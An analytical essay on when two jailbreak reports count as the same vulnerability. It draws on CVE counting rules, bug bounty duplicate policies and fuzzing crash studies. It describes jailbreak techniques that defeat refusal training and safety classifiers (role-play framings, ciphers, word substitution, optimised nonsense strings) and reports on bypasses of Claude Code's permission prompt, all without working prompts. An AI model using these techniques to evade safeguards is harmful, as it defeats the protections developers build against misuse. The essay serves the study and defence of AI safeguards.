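# When Two Jailbreaks Count as the Same Vulnerability

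## Jailbreaks, vulnerabilities and why people count them

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model to get help that its safeguards are meant to block. Companies that offer large language models to the public train them to decline certain requests, such as those for help with a biological weapon or with breaking into a computer network, and put further checks around them. People keep finding ways past these defences, and some developers pay for reports of new jailbreaks. In June 2026 the US government placed export controls on two models after learning of a single report. Whoever receives such a report has to decide whether it describes a new flaw or one the developer already knows about, and the field has no agreed rule for deciding.

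### How developers protect a deployed model

The innermost protection is refusal training. The developer trains the model on harmful requests and rewards it for declining them, until it also declines similar requests that were not in its training data. Safety classifiers add a layer around the model. They are separate, usually smaller AI systems that screen the model's inputs, outputs or internal activity. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), when a classifier for Claude Fable 5 blocks a request, the user sees a notice and a less capable model answers instead.

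Classifiers block some harmless requests and miss some harmful ones, so a developer has to choose which mistake to prefer. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, and calls this over-blocking a safety margin. It made the margin for Fable 5 wider than for any earlier model. Anthropic also uses the margin to grade jailbreaks. A minor jailbreak unlocks only requests within the margin, where the answers are unlikely to do harm. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks some specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a wide range of them.

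Access controls and offline monitoring are two further safeguards. Access controls limit who can use a model. For example, Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, only to selected partners. Offline monitoring means reviewing past use for signs of abuse. It happens too late to stop the first harmful answer, but the developer can use it to find out that one got through.

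To get that first answer, a user has to defeat both the refusal training and the classifiers. A prompt might get the model to comply but trigger a classifier that reads the output, or it might get past the classifier but be too garbled for the model to follow. A successful jailbreak is an input on which every layer fails at once. It doesn't change the system, so the next person who asks plainly will still be refused.

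The difficulty of jailbreaking a model varies enormously. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about testing safeguards with the leading developers, Davies described one model that a publicly available attack broke in about ten minutes and another, released six months later, that took over seven hours to break. A single model could take about five hours to break on biological misuse and ten minutes on other harmful topics, because its developer had concentrated on biology. Davies's team had broken every model it tried. Anthropic reported that testers spent thousands of hours on Fable 5's safeguards before its launch without finding a universal jailbreak.

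### Prompt, technique and weakness

In everyday use, "jailbreak" can mean the exact prompt someone sends. It can also mean the technique behind the prompt, such as role-play or encoding, which another person could reuse in entirely different words. People also use the word for the weakness that lets the technique work, such as refusal training that included hardly any requests in cipher.

Developers and testers switch between these meanings. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered its top reward for a prompt, while Anthropic defines jailbreaks as techniques. *Security Stress Test* (2026), a report by FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests AI safeguards, infers a weakness from a prompt. Its researchers found that a public jailbreak written for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and concluded that the "previously known vulnerability remains completely unpatched".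 That is probably right, but they observed only that the prompt still worked. The new model could in principle have lost the old weakness and acquired another that the same prompt exploits.

Analysts have similar trouble with prompt injection, a related attack in which someone plants instructions in text that a model processes. In *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection*, McHugh (2026) complains that two analysts cannot agree whether a well-known role-play prompt and white text hidden in a résumé are "the same kind of thing". McHugh proposes splitting every attack into seven components and labelling it by the attacker's aim, regardless of wording. The scheme puts role-play and encoding in different components, which seems sensible. However, machine-optimised strings of nonsense appear under both, and developers can learn little from the attacker's aim about which safeguard failed.

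### Exploit, vulnerability and class of weakness

Software security distinguishes between exploits, vulnerabilities and weaknesses. An exploit is the code or input that carries out an attack. A vulnerability is the flaw in a particular product that the exploit uses. MITRE, an American non-profit, maintains the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a list of kinds of mistake. Its *CWE Glossary* defines a weakness as a condition that could, under certain circumstances, contribute to the introduction of vulnerabilities. A separate catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), gives each publicly disclosed vulnerability its own identifier. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) put the CVE total for 2025 at 48,171 and reported a forecast of 70,135 for 2026.

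One CVE record, which the Luxembourg incident response centre CIRCL republishes, shows how a weakness, a vulnerability and an exploit are related. The weakness is CWE-1427, "Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting", in which a program passes untrusted text to a language model without first making it safe. The vulnerability is an instance of this weakness in GitLab, a product for storing and managing code, and affects versions from 16.0 up to the repaired releases. The exploit is in a technical report that the finder filed through GitLab's bounty programme. The same kind of mistake in another product's code would fall under the same CWE entry but get a new CVE identifier.

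CWE entries range from the very general ("Incorrect Calculation") to the very specific ("Use of sizeof() on a Pointer Type"). Two flaws can therefore share a general entry but fall under different specific ones, so whether they involve the same weakness depends on the level chosen.

In a jailbreak, the prompt corresponds to the exploit, and the technique corresponds to what MITRE calls an attack pattern, the common approach to exploiting a weakness. The counterpart of the vulnerability is harder to identify. A programmer can usually point to the lines of code that let an exploit through, but a language model's behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers, and finding the ones responsible for a failure is itself a research problem.

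It is also uncertain whether a jailbreak reveals a vulnerability in the CVE sense. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) forbid the organisations that assign identifiers from basing that decision solely on the type of technology, and list artificial intelligence as an example. But the rules also advise against treating a bypass of "inherently imperfect detection" as a vulnerability, unless the detection method is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific flaw. A safety classifier looks very much like imperfect detection, and Anthropic considers it probably impossible to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks.

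In practice, most jailbreaks stay out of the CVE catalogue. OpenAI (2025), which assigns CVE identifiers for its own products, does not assign them to prompt jailbreaks and asks people to report those elsewhere. NVIDIA argues that a model's statistical behaviours are not vulnerabilities by CVE's definition, and the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* record a working group's view that most issues arise in applications of AI models rather than in the models. Vendors' disclosure policies often omit jailbreaks too. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) found 71% coverage for prompt injection and 27% for jailbreaking.

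### Who needs a count

Companies that pay bounties have the most direct need to count jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* offers up to $35,000 "per novel, universal jailbreak", so someone at Anthropic must judge whether a jailbreak is new. If the judge counts one flaw as several (over-splitting), the company pays repeatedly for the same discovery and gives researchers a reason to submit reworded versions of it. If the judge counts several flaws as one (over-merging), a researcher who found something new goes unpaid and may not report the next find.

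Some of OpenAI's bounty rules largely avoid the question of whether two jailbreaks are the same. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) reserved its $25,000 reward for the first universal jailbreak to clear all five test questions. Later finders were eligible only for smaller discretionary awards, however different their attacks. The GPT-5 programme paid $25,000 for one prompt that cleared ten questions and $10,000 to the first team that did it with several prompts. That rule requires counting prompts, which is easy, but not the weaknesses behind them. In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) turned the biology bounty into a continuing programme and doubled the top reward to $50,000. The problem of repeat discoveries is harder to avoid when rewards are offered indefinitely.

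The company that pays for jailbreak reports usually also judges them. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, which FAR.AI's chief executive, Gleave, co-wrote, complains that laboratories contest the severity of findings and decide alone when to update their safeguards.

For a developer planning repairs, the count is a list of work, and each repair has drawbacks. After Amazon researchers reported a way past Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. A developer who over-splits may build five such patches where one would do, and users get the false alarms from all five. A developer who over-merges marks a flaw as fixed while it is still open. The public bounty programme that OpenAI (2026) launched in March excludes jailbreaks,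 and unlisted flaws may qualify case by case if they have "actionable, discrete remediation steps", which many jailbreaks lack.

Comparing models by the number of jailbreaks found would be misleading, since fifty rewordings of one attack could make a model look fifty times worse than another. Evaluators mostly use other measures. Davies uses the hours his team needs, and calls this a rough metric. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), also from FAR.AI, ranks models by what a reliable jailbreak would cost an attacker. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did not break. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance of a break within one attempt, which for chemical misuse was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon in November 2026. These measures only partly avoid the counting problem. A success rate depends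 on which attacks the tester runs, and a test set full of near-copies gives too much weight to one weakness.

Governments have to judge what a report means for public risk, sometimes within days. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. On June 12, after learning of the Amazon report, the government imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended both models for all users. The controls were lifted by June 30. Meanwhile, Anthropic had found in its own tests that several weaker models could identify the same software vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had identified in the report. An official reading about one bypass needs to know how serious it is and whether it is isolated or one of many related bypasses. The official may think a safeguard is weaker than it is if variants of one vulnerability are counted separately, or stronger than it is if distinct vulnerabilities are counted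 as one.

Work on shared standards has so far focused on how severe a jailbreak is. The draft scale that Anthropic published after restoring access has five levels, from informational to critical, and adds up scores for four things: how much capability the jailbreak gives an attacker, how many distinct tasks it works on, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily others could obtain it. In November, Ferreira (2026) reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had proposed a rating in the style of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which is used to rate severity in software security. People using a severity scale still have to decide which jailbreaks are the same. Anthropic scores breadth by the number of tasks on which "the same jailbreak technique" works, so five reports that each cover one task will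 score low on breadth if they are counted separately but high if they are merged into one technique.

### Four reports and the meaning of "the same flaw"

Suppose a developer receives four jailbreak reports in one week. Each describes a successful attempt to get the same forbidden help from the same model, protected by the same classifiers.

- **R1** is a role-play framing, in which the user asks the model to answer as a fictional character.
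- **R2** is the same framing with a new character and new wording.
- **R3** is R1 put into a simple cipher.
- **R4** is a plain request followed by a string of apparent nonsense, which a computer program has optimised to make the model comply.

People who sort reports by flaw usually assume that "exploits the same flaw as" is an equivalence relation. This means it is reflexive (every report exploits the same flaw as itself), symmetric (if R1 exploits the same flaw as R2, then R2 exploits the same flaw as R1) and transitive (if R1 exploits the same flaw as R2, and R2 the same flaw as R3, then R1 exploits the same flaw as R3). "Has the same birthday as" is an equivalence relation among people, but "lives within a mile of" is not transitive, because a chain of neighbours can stretch across a country.

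The properties of an equivalence relation matter because they ensure that each item in a collection belongs to exactly one group, and the number of groups is the count. Four reports can be grouped in fifteen ways. One gives a single flaw, seven give two, six give three, and one gives four.

Symmetry can fail if the test is whether a fix for one attack stops another. A fix for R3 that decodes ciphers and then looks for role-play might also stop R1, but a fix for R1 that looks for role-play only in plain text would let R3 through. Transitivity fails easily for any test based on resemblance. Someone could reword R1 in small steps, with each version looking like a copy of the one before, until the last had nothing in common with the first.

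R3 may depend on two weaknesses, one to role-play and another to enciphered text. MITRE calls a combination of weaknesses that must all be present a composite, and notes that removing any one of them eliminates or sharply reduces the risk. If R3 is a composite, it shares one weakness with R1 and the other with any cipher attack that exploits the same weakness without role-play, even though R1 and that attack have no weakness in common. Grouping reports by weakness would then put R3 in two groups, and the numbers of reports, weaknesses and repairs could all differ.

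## One fix, one flaw: the rule in software security and bug bounties

In software security, two reports usually count as the same flaw if one repair removes both. The organisation behind the CVE catalogue counts vulnerabilities this way, and bug bounty platforms advise their clients to do the same. A reworded exploit doesn't count as a new flaw, because the repair that stops the original also stops the reworded version. Exploits that look alike count as separate flaws if they need separate repairs.

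### Counting in the CVE catalogue

CVE analysts used to count vulnerabilities by type of mistake. *Suggestions for Simplifying the Common Vulnerability and Exposures (CVE) Counting Method* (2016), which the research institute HSSEDI wrote for the US Department of Homeland Security, describes this older method. One type was the buffer overflow, in which a program writes more data into a block of memory than the block can hold. Two bugs of the same type in the same version of a product shared one identifier, even if they needed separate repairs.

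HSSEDI proposed to stop using bug types, partly because security specialists had never agreed on what a type was. Some defined it by cause, others by impact or method of attack. Determining a bug's type also took a lot of research, and HSSEDI estimated that analysts would process requests about 10% faster if they skipped that step. Analysts would instead ask whether a vendor could fix one bug without fixing the others.

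The CVE Program adopted this test. Under its current rules, in force since August 2026, vulnerabilities that are "Independently Fixable" should get different identifiers. If the organisation assigning identifiers is unsure whether two issues are independently fixable, it should assign only one. It can assign identifiers before a fix exists. The program's older *CVE Counting Rules* explain that what matters is whether the vendor could fix the bugs separately, whether or not it does. Five such bugs still count separately if the vendor fixes them all in a single update.

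If a buffer overflow occurs only when a number elsewhere in the program grows too large for its allotted space, the CVE Program counts the two conditions as one vulnerability because one depends on the other. But an analyst following the CVE rules would probably count two vulnerabilities in R3, the role-play request in a cipher. R1 exploits the role-play weakness without a cipher, so that weakness doesn't depend on the cipher weakness.

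Under the same rules, products that share the vulnerable code share one identifier. Products should each get their own if their code is separate or if nobody knows whether it is shared. When a fix is incomplete, the assigning organisation may treat what remains as a new vulnerability or keep the old identifier. By analogy, the rules would allow either treatment of the few cases that still get past the classifier Anthropic trained after the Amazon report.

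The CVE Program lets whoever assigns an identifier decide how to interpret "Independently Fixable". It also lets them merge or split identifiers later, so merging in doubtful cases does little lasting damage. But a bounty programme that merged doubtful cases would not pay the second finder, and correcting the mistake would mean paying them months later.

### The test on bounty platforms

Bounty platforms such as Intigriti run reward programmes for other companies. In *Duplicate, related or known vulnerability reports*, Anderson advises Intigriti's clients to ask whether the fix for the first report would also have fixed the second. If the company has to apply two fixes, for example at two different addresses of a web service, the second report isn't a duplicate.

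The answer can depend on which report came first, because a fix for R3 might stop R1 while a fix for R1 lets R3 through. In that case, R1 is a duplicate and only R3 earns a reward if R3 arrives first, but both earn rewards if R1 arrives first.

Bugcrowd's *Introduction to Bug Bounty Duplicates* describes a researcher who reports ten SQL injection flaws in one application. In an SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a field such as a search box, and the application runs them. Bugcrowd considers it misguided for the company to pay for one report and close the other nine as duplicates just because all ten are the same kind of mistake. If the researcher had reported only one flaw and the company had fixed it, the other nine would very probably still be there. A few of the ten may be true duplicates, but only if fixing one leaves nothing to fix for another.

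There can also be far more reports than flaws. Bugcrowd describes fifteen reports of cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a web page to run hostile code in a visitor's browser. The reports concern many pages but only three parameters in the web address, so they would most often count as three flaws. In another example, a researcher reports fifty pages that lack protection against forged requests. If the application has no such protection anywhere, switching it on may fix all fifty pages, and Bugcrowd pays for one flaw. If 45 of the pages had the protection and only five lacked it, those five would count as separate flaws.

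The company in the first example could block all ten SQL injections with one rule in a web application firewall, which filters requests before they reach the application. Bugcrowd doesn't accept this as a single fix. The application would still be vulnerable, and someone would eventually find a way around the filter. Bugcrowd therefore bases rewards on the changes the underlying code needs.

### What crash studies found

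Fuzzing provides the best evidence that counting flaws by surface signs gives wrong totals. A fuzzer feeds huge numbers of altered inputs to another program and records the ones that crash it. One bug can cause thousands of crashes. Testers usually have to sort the crashes before anyone has fixed the bugs, so they rely on signs such as the route the program took before it crashed.

Klees and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*, checked two of these signs against real repairs. They fuzzed an old version of cxxfilt, a small utility that decodes C++ function names, and collected 57,142 crashing inputs. Developers had since repaired most of the bugs. The researchers built 812 versions from the program's development history and ran every input on every version. If an input stopped causing a crash after a change, they attributed the crash to the bug that the change had fixed. They added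 memory checks to detect changes that hid a bug without fixing it, and read each repair to see whether it fixed more than one bug. This left nine repairs and therefore nine bugs.

The first sign was the execution path. AFL, a popular fuzzer, treats a crash as new if the program took a step not seen in any earlier crash, or skipped a step seen in all of them. By this measure the nine bugs produced 57,044 "unique" crashes, an average of over 6,000 per bug. Some of the excess arises because AFL compared crashes only within each 24-hour run, while the total covers many runs. But no run found more than eight of the bugs, and Klees and colleagues concluded that the method overcounts massively.

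The second sign was the stack hash. At the moment of a crash, the call stack lists the functions that the program was in the middle of running. Testers take the most recent few (three in this study), turn them into a short code called a hash, and assume that crashes with the same hash come from the same bug. Stack hashing did much better, with 595 hashes for nine bugs. However, about 16% of the hashes belonged to more than one bug. Four of the nine bugs illustrate the range of results:

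| Bug | Crashing inputs | Different stack hashes | Hashes shared with other crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 31,103 | 362 | 19 |
| E | 12,118 | 15 | 11 |
| H | 568 | 1 | 0 |
| G | 2 | 2 | 2 |

A tester who relied on hashes would count bug B as hundreds of bugs. This can happen when a program reaches the same faulty code from many different functions, because the functions on the stack then differ. The tester might also have missed bug G. Only two inputs triggered it, and both had hashes that also turned up in other crashes, so the tester might have discarded them as duplicates. Hashes can match when two separate mistakes damage data that the same function uses later, because the program then crashes in the same place.

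Miscounting also distorted a comparison between fuzzers. AFLFast, a variant of AFL, found far more "unique" crashes than AFL (p = 10⁻¹⁰), but the difference in actual bugs was small and fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.066).

The study doesn't independently show that counting repairs is correct. Klees and colleagues defined a bug by its repair and measured execution paths and stack hashes against that definition, so neither method could do better than counting repairs. They call the question of what makes a bug distinct subjective, and they used judgement to split one large change into five repairs. They also tested only one program. But the gap between nine and 57,044 is so large that a few different decisions about repairs would hardly matter.

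Testers still use patches as the standard when they have them. To evaluate a way of grouping crashes, for example, *FuzzerAid* (2022) labels each crash with the developers' patch that stops it. Without patches, testers fall back on surface signs. *Revisiting Neural Program Smoothing for Fuzzing* (2023) identifies a bug by the full list of addresses on the call stack. A bounty judge has a similar problem because the company often has to decide whether to pay before it has fixed anything.

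A rough repair may be enough to show which crashes share a bug. *Semantic Crash Bucketing* (van Tonder, Kotheimer and Le Goues, 2018) presents a tool that makes a crude patch for a crash and then checks which other crashes the patch stops. For instance, if a program crashed because it tried to use an empty memory reference, the tool inserts a check that shuts the program down safely when the reference is empty. Each patch took 18 seconds on average to make and test. For 19 of 21 bugs in six software projects, the crude patches grouped the crashes exactly as the real repairs did. In its default setting, Honggfuzz, a fuzzer with its own method of sorting crashes, left 1,037 duplicate reports, which the crude patches reduced to two.

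A developer could try something similar with jailbreaks by training a small classifier on one report and running it on the next. This would work only if fix transfer (the degree to which a fix for one attack also stops another) reflects the flaw and not just the classifier.

### Which repair sets the count

Van Tonder and colleagues also give the rule a precise form. Let P be a program with several bugs, let b₁, b₂ and so on be the sets of inputs that crash it because of bug 1, bug 2 and so on, and let Tᵢ be the correct fix for bug i. The grouping is ideal if, for every bug i:

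- the repaired program Tᵢ(P) runs every input in bᵢ without crashing;
- Tᵢ(P) still crashes on every input that belongs to any other bug.

Under these conditions, "has the same fix as" is an equivalence relation, so every crash belongs to exactly one group and the groups can be counted. To apply the definition to jailbreaks, one would replace "crashes" with "gives the harmful answer".

The scheme fails when an input involves two bugs. If either bug is enough to crash the program, neither fix alone stops the crash, so the input belongs to no group. If the crash needs both bugs, either fix stops it, so the input belongs to two groups, as R3 would if it depended on two weaknesses. Van Tonder and colleagues could ignore such inputs because fuzzers typically trigger one bug at a time. Jailbreak writers often combine techniques deliberately, so inputs that exploit two weaknesses are probably much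 more common in their reports.

The definition also depends on everyone agreeing on the correct fix. Van Tonder and colleagues warn that putting an exit command at the start of a program would stop every crash and make all its bugs look like one. A language model that refused every request would be "fixed" in the same sense. At the other extreme, a developer could block only the exact text of R1. R2 would still get through, so by a literal reading of "independently fixable" the two would be separate flaws, as would any two prompts that differ by a word.

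Programmers can usually reject both extremes by considering what the code is for. Klees and colleagues give the example of a length check that stops a buffer overrun. It works for all inputs that are too long and need not affect the others. A developer repairing a safeguard has no such natural boundary. Training a classifier on more kinds of role-play will make it stop more attacks, but it may also block more requests from novelists. How broad to make the fix depends partly on how many false alarms the developer will accept.

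The number of flaws in the four reports depends on which fix the developer chooses. If the developer blocks exact texts, there are four flaws. Training the model to refuse forbidden requests in role-play, whatever the wording and even in cipher, would stop R1, R2 and R3 but probably not R4, the string of optimised nonsense, so there would be two flaws. An output classifier that recognised the forbidden answer could stop all four, and there would be one flaw.

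Whether improving an output classifier counts as a fix depends on what the developer wants to repair. Bugcrowd would presumably object that a classifier, like a firewall, leaves the model behind it as vulnerable as before, which is reasonable if the developer wants to repair the model. But Anthropic limits its model safety bounty to jailbreaks that get past the Constitutional Classifiers guarding its models, so in that programme improving the classifiers repairs what failed. Before using the one-fix rule for jailbreaks, a programme would have to decide which layer it wants fixed and how much over-blocking it will tolerate. None of the jailbreak programmes below publishes such a decision.

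### How 0DIN handles duplicates

0DIN, Mozilla's bounty programme for generative AI, buys jailbreaks of many companies' models. Under the "Duplicate Discoveries" section of its terms, updated in October 2026, two researchers who report the same bug of medium or higher severity within seven days share the bounty, and the better report gets something extra. For a low-severity bug, the first report earns the full amount, the second 50% and the third 20%, and later finders only share the credit.

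The terms state what a duplicate earns but not how 0DIN identifies one. They require a submission to be "original" and previously unreported, but they don't define "original" or mention repairs. 0DIN's team evaluates submissions, and the bounties are discretionary. The rule on timing is much clearer, because 0DIN goes by its internal database clock.

Sharing bounties at least reduces the second finder's loss when a report is wrongly called a duplicate. 0DIN pays up to $500 for a low-severity jailbreak, so that finder would lose at most $250. But it pays up to $5,000 for a high-severity one, and its terms don't guarantee any payment for a duplicate that arrives on the eighth day.

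In March 2026 0DIN also began buying only jailbreaks that work in at least two of the harm areas it tests, such as making illegal drugs and reproducing copyrighted books (Eddings 2026, *0DIN Expands*). Eddings calls a jailbreak that works in only one area "a tuning artifact, not a fundamental vulnerability", and says the vendor's patch resolves it. A jailbreak that works in several areas supposedly exploits a deeper weakness and is harder to patch.

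0DIN's policy is almost the reverse of the software rule. It no longer pays for flaws that a vendor can fix with a single patch, which are the ones CVE analysts find easy to count. OpenAI, by contrast, looks for discrete remedies when it considers unlisted flaws for its public safety bounty. Eddings may be right that broad jailbreaks matter more, but if they are also harder to patch, analysts are less likely to find a single repair that they can use to tell two of them apart.

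0DIN scores jailbreaks out of ten with a formula:

score = 10 × (0.25 × BV + 0.15 × BM + 0.3 × RT + 0.3 × FD)

BV and BM are the shares of vendors and models affected, RT is how well the jailbreak adapts to different kinds of content, and FD is the quality of the harmful answers. A jailbreak that affects half the vendors and half the models and gives answers of full quality scores 5 + 3 × RT. Assuming RT runs from 0 to 1, it would score 8 if it worked for every kind of content and 5.6 if its RT were 0.2. A researcher who splits one broad jailbreak into several narrow reports therefore lowers the score of each, and a report limited to one harm area is now ineligible. But the formula doesn't measure whether a jailbreak is new, so 0DIN still needs another way to recognise a reworded version of a broad technique.

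### Anthropic's two rules

Anthropic has different rules for ordinary security flaws and for jailbreaks. In its security bounty, which covers infrastructure and code, it pays one bounty for several vulnerabilities with "one underlying issue" and rewards only the first reproducible report. This is close to the CVE approach, though Anthropic doesn't define "underlying issue".

The policy published in May 2026 applies the rule in an unusual way. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, asks for permission to run a command, and researchers had been reporting ways around that prompt. Anthropic was preparing a more general fix and warned that it would probably close new reports as duplicates if the fix would cover them. Those reports might describe quite different routes around the prompt, and researchers can't check whether an unreleased fix will stop a particular route.

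Anderson recommends a fairer procedure for widespread flaws. The company can announce that a class of vulnerability is temporarily out of scope while it works on the general problem. It should still treat the reports it received before the announcement as valid and unique.

Anthropic's security bounty excludes jailbreaks, which go to the model safety programme instead. That programme rewards jailbreaks that are both novel and universal. Anthropic defines "universal" there but not "novel", and doesn't repeat the security bounty's rule about underlying issues. A jailbreak could count as novel because its wording is new, its technique is new, or existing fixes don't stop it.

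The programme is partly meant for reporting jailbreaks that are already public, but it isn't clear whether one that has circulated online but never reached Anthropic would qualify as novel. Anthropic applies its own criteria and an internal grading rubric, and the published terms don't mention an outside judge. Participants sign a non-disclosure agreement that covers even resolved jailbreaks. If Anthropic tells a researcher that someone else has already reported the same jailbreak, the researcher has no way to compare the two.

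### OpenAI's first-past-the-post prizes

OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) and the earlier bounty for OpenAI's ChatGPT agent both had a second, smaller prize for the first team to get all ten questions answered using several prompts. The GPT-5.5 bounty, which opened in April 2026, announced no such prize, so a set of narrow jailbreaks that together got every question answered could earn only a discretionary award.

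The continuing programme that replaced these contests in July rewards "a universal jailbreak". OpenAI's announcement doesn't limit the reward to the first one and contains no rule about duplicates. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 were both eligible for a few weeks, but it is unclear from the announcement whether a prompt that defeated both would earn one reward or two. By analogy with the CVE rules, the answer would depend on whether the models share the flaw. Applicants sign a non-disclosure agreement here too, so accepted researchers may know of more detailed rules.

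### The February 2025 challenge

In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to jailbreak a demonstration version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded by new classifiers. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people took part and spent about 3,700 hours in total. They had to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to get all eight answers and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

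Nobody succeeded until the sixth day. By the end, four entrants had answered all eight questions:

- Altynbek Ismailov and Salia Asanova, working as a team, won the $20,000 prize for a universal jailbreak.
- Valen Tagliabue was the first to answer all eight and won the $10,000 prize.
- Hunter Senft-Grupp had what Anthropic called a borderline-universal jailbreak.
- Andres Aldana answered all eight without a universal jailbreak.

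Anthropic then paid the other two as well, which brought the total to $55,000. Senft-Grupp and Aldana therefore received $25,000 between them, though neither had won an advertised prize. HackerOne, which helped run the challenge, adds in *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* that Tagliabue and Aldana used several individual jailbreaks.

To award the larger prize, Anthropic had to decide whether an entrant had used one jailbreak or several on eight questions. Senft-Grupp's attack needed substantial changes for some questions, and for the last one it included parts of the answer. Anthropic considered this a borderline case. The decision depended on how much an attack could change and still count as the same attack, and Anthropic didn't have to ask what fix would stop it.

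Anthropic couldn't have tested a repair during the week-long challenge, because it deliberately left the classifiers unchanged throughout. It listed the most successful strategies, which included ciphers, role-play and replacing dangerous words with harmless ones, but it didn't report how many separate weaknesses the four winning entries exploited. All four could have exploited the same weakness in different ways. The number didn't affect the prizes, but a developer planning repairs would need to know it.

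The programmer Simon Willison had criticised an earlier private round for rewarding only universal jailbreaks. In that round 183 people tried for two months to get answers to ten questions with a single jailbreak, and all failed. Willison thought a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still have revealed worrying gaps. Anthropic partly met this criticism by paying all four successful entrants in February, but it paid only people who had got answers to every question.

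### Incentives to split and to merge

Splitting one finding into reworded reports can be profitable even if the judge catches nearly all of them. Suppose the reward is $35,000 and a researcher can reword an old jailbreak in an hour. If the judge has a 1% chance of accepting it as new, the attempt is worth $350 on average. AI models can produce rewordings in bulk, so each attempt takes even less work. The one-fix rule removes most of this incentive if the judge applies it properly, because a rewording that the existing fix blocks earns nothing.

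The rule can also encourage researchers to hold findings back. Someone who knows three variants of an attack might report one, wait for the fix, and then submit whichever variants still work. Bugcrowd treats anything that a general fix fails to cover as a new flaw and recommends paying for it. Waiting could therefore earn the researcher two or three rewards, when reporting all three variants at once might earn only one. The main risk of waiting is that someone else reports the other variants first. The delay also keeps the developer from learning about variants that would have helped it build a better fix.

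Prizes for universal jailbreaks instead encourage researchers to merge their findings. Under the OpenAI programme, five narrow jailbreaks that each work on one question would earn at most some discretionary awards, while a single prompt that combined them and worked on every question could earn $50,000. The developer would then receive one report of five weaknesses. Fixing one would stop the prompt from being universal but might leave the other four open.

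The company has an incentive to merge too many reports because each one it rules a duplicate saves it a bounty. Bugcrowd tries to limit this with a principle it calls "touch the code, pay the bug", which says a company should pay for an eligible report that causes it to change something. In ordinary software, a researcher can sometimes check whether the company followed this principle by testing whether a patch appeared after the report. This is harder with a safety classifier, which a developer may retrain on many reports at once. Even someone inside the company might struggle to tell which report caused an attack to stop working.

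Companies have some reason to be generous, because their reputation is at stake. Anderson warns that researchers may move to another programme if a company marks their reports as duplicates without a proper explanation. But the explanation would often have to describe the earlier jailbreak, which the company has good reason to keep secret. The CVE Program has a formal procedure for anyone who disputes how an organisation has counted vulnerabilities, while the published terms of the jailbreak programmes at 0DIN, Anthropic and OpenAI describe no comparable way to appeal.

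## Same wording or same technique

On one view, two jailbreaks are the same if their wording is similar or if their writers used the same techniques. A bounty judge usually has to decide about a report before anyone has built a repair, and can apply this test the day the report arrives by reading the prompts, without access to the model's internals. An outside evaluator who can't fix the model but needs to keep near-copies out of a test set can also use it. If the company shows a researcher the earlier prompt, the researcher can check the comparison too.

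### Matching the text

A very crude version compares only the opening of each prompt. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) did this in *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* when they merged two collections of jailbreaks from 2023. One came from JailbreakChat, a website where users posted jailbreaks and voted on them, and the other from forums and prompt-sharing sites such as Reddit and FlowGPT. They treated a forum prompt as a copy if its first 150 characters matched those of one of 76 JailbreakChat prompts. They did this to check dates, not to count flaws. They assumed each JailbreakChat prompt became known on the day its votes peaked, and they dropped 18 copies dated earlier than that.

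Grouping jailbreaks by their first 150 characters would give a judge a definite but often wrong number of flaws. The number is definite because having the same first 150 characters is an equivalence relation. It can be too high, because anyone can avoid a match by adding a greeting at the start, and R2, which has the same role-play framing as R1 but new wording throughout, would count as a separate flaw. It can also be too low, because two writers might copy the same stock opening and then continue with quite different attacks.

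Comparing whole prompts creates another problem, because a prompt usually contains both a reusable template and a specific harmful request. Piet and colleagues built 3,000 of their roughly 3,900 jailbreaks by sampling JailbreakChat templates according to their popularity on each day, then adding a different harmful request to each. The 3,000 prompts contain only 74 templates, so counting distinct texts would give a number about forty times too high. To count templates, one must first remove the requests, which GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, did correctly for 95% of the prompts in a test.

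A trained classifier can recognise some rewordings that an exact match would miss. Piet and colleagues trained one on the first month of their data and left it unchanged. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. They also retrained a version every week on its own past classifications, with no new human labels. This version caught 99.7% of jailbreaks over the whole period and flagged 0.1% of harmless prompts.

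Each week's jailbreaks were evidently similar enough to earlier ones for the classifier to keep up, but some later ones no longer looked like those from the first month, so resemblance was not transitive in these data. The jailbreaks changed slowly, though this may be partly due to the researchers' sampling, since a popular template could appear in the data for months.

The retrained classifier did badly on attacks of a type it had never seen. The researchers took 24 strings of apparent nonsense produced by GCG, an automated search method, and attached each to 50 harmful requests. Of the resulting prompts that got harmful answers, the classifier caught 14%. For AutoDAN, another automated method, it caught 10%. R4 is an attack of this sort, so a judge who went by resemblance would list it separately from the role-play reports. That may well be correct, but the classifier's failure doesn't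 prove it, because two prompts can look entirely different and still exploit the same gap in the safeguards.

### Clusters of prompts and tactics

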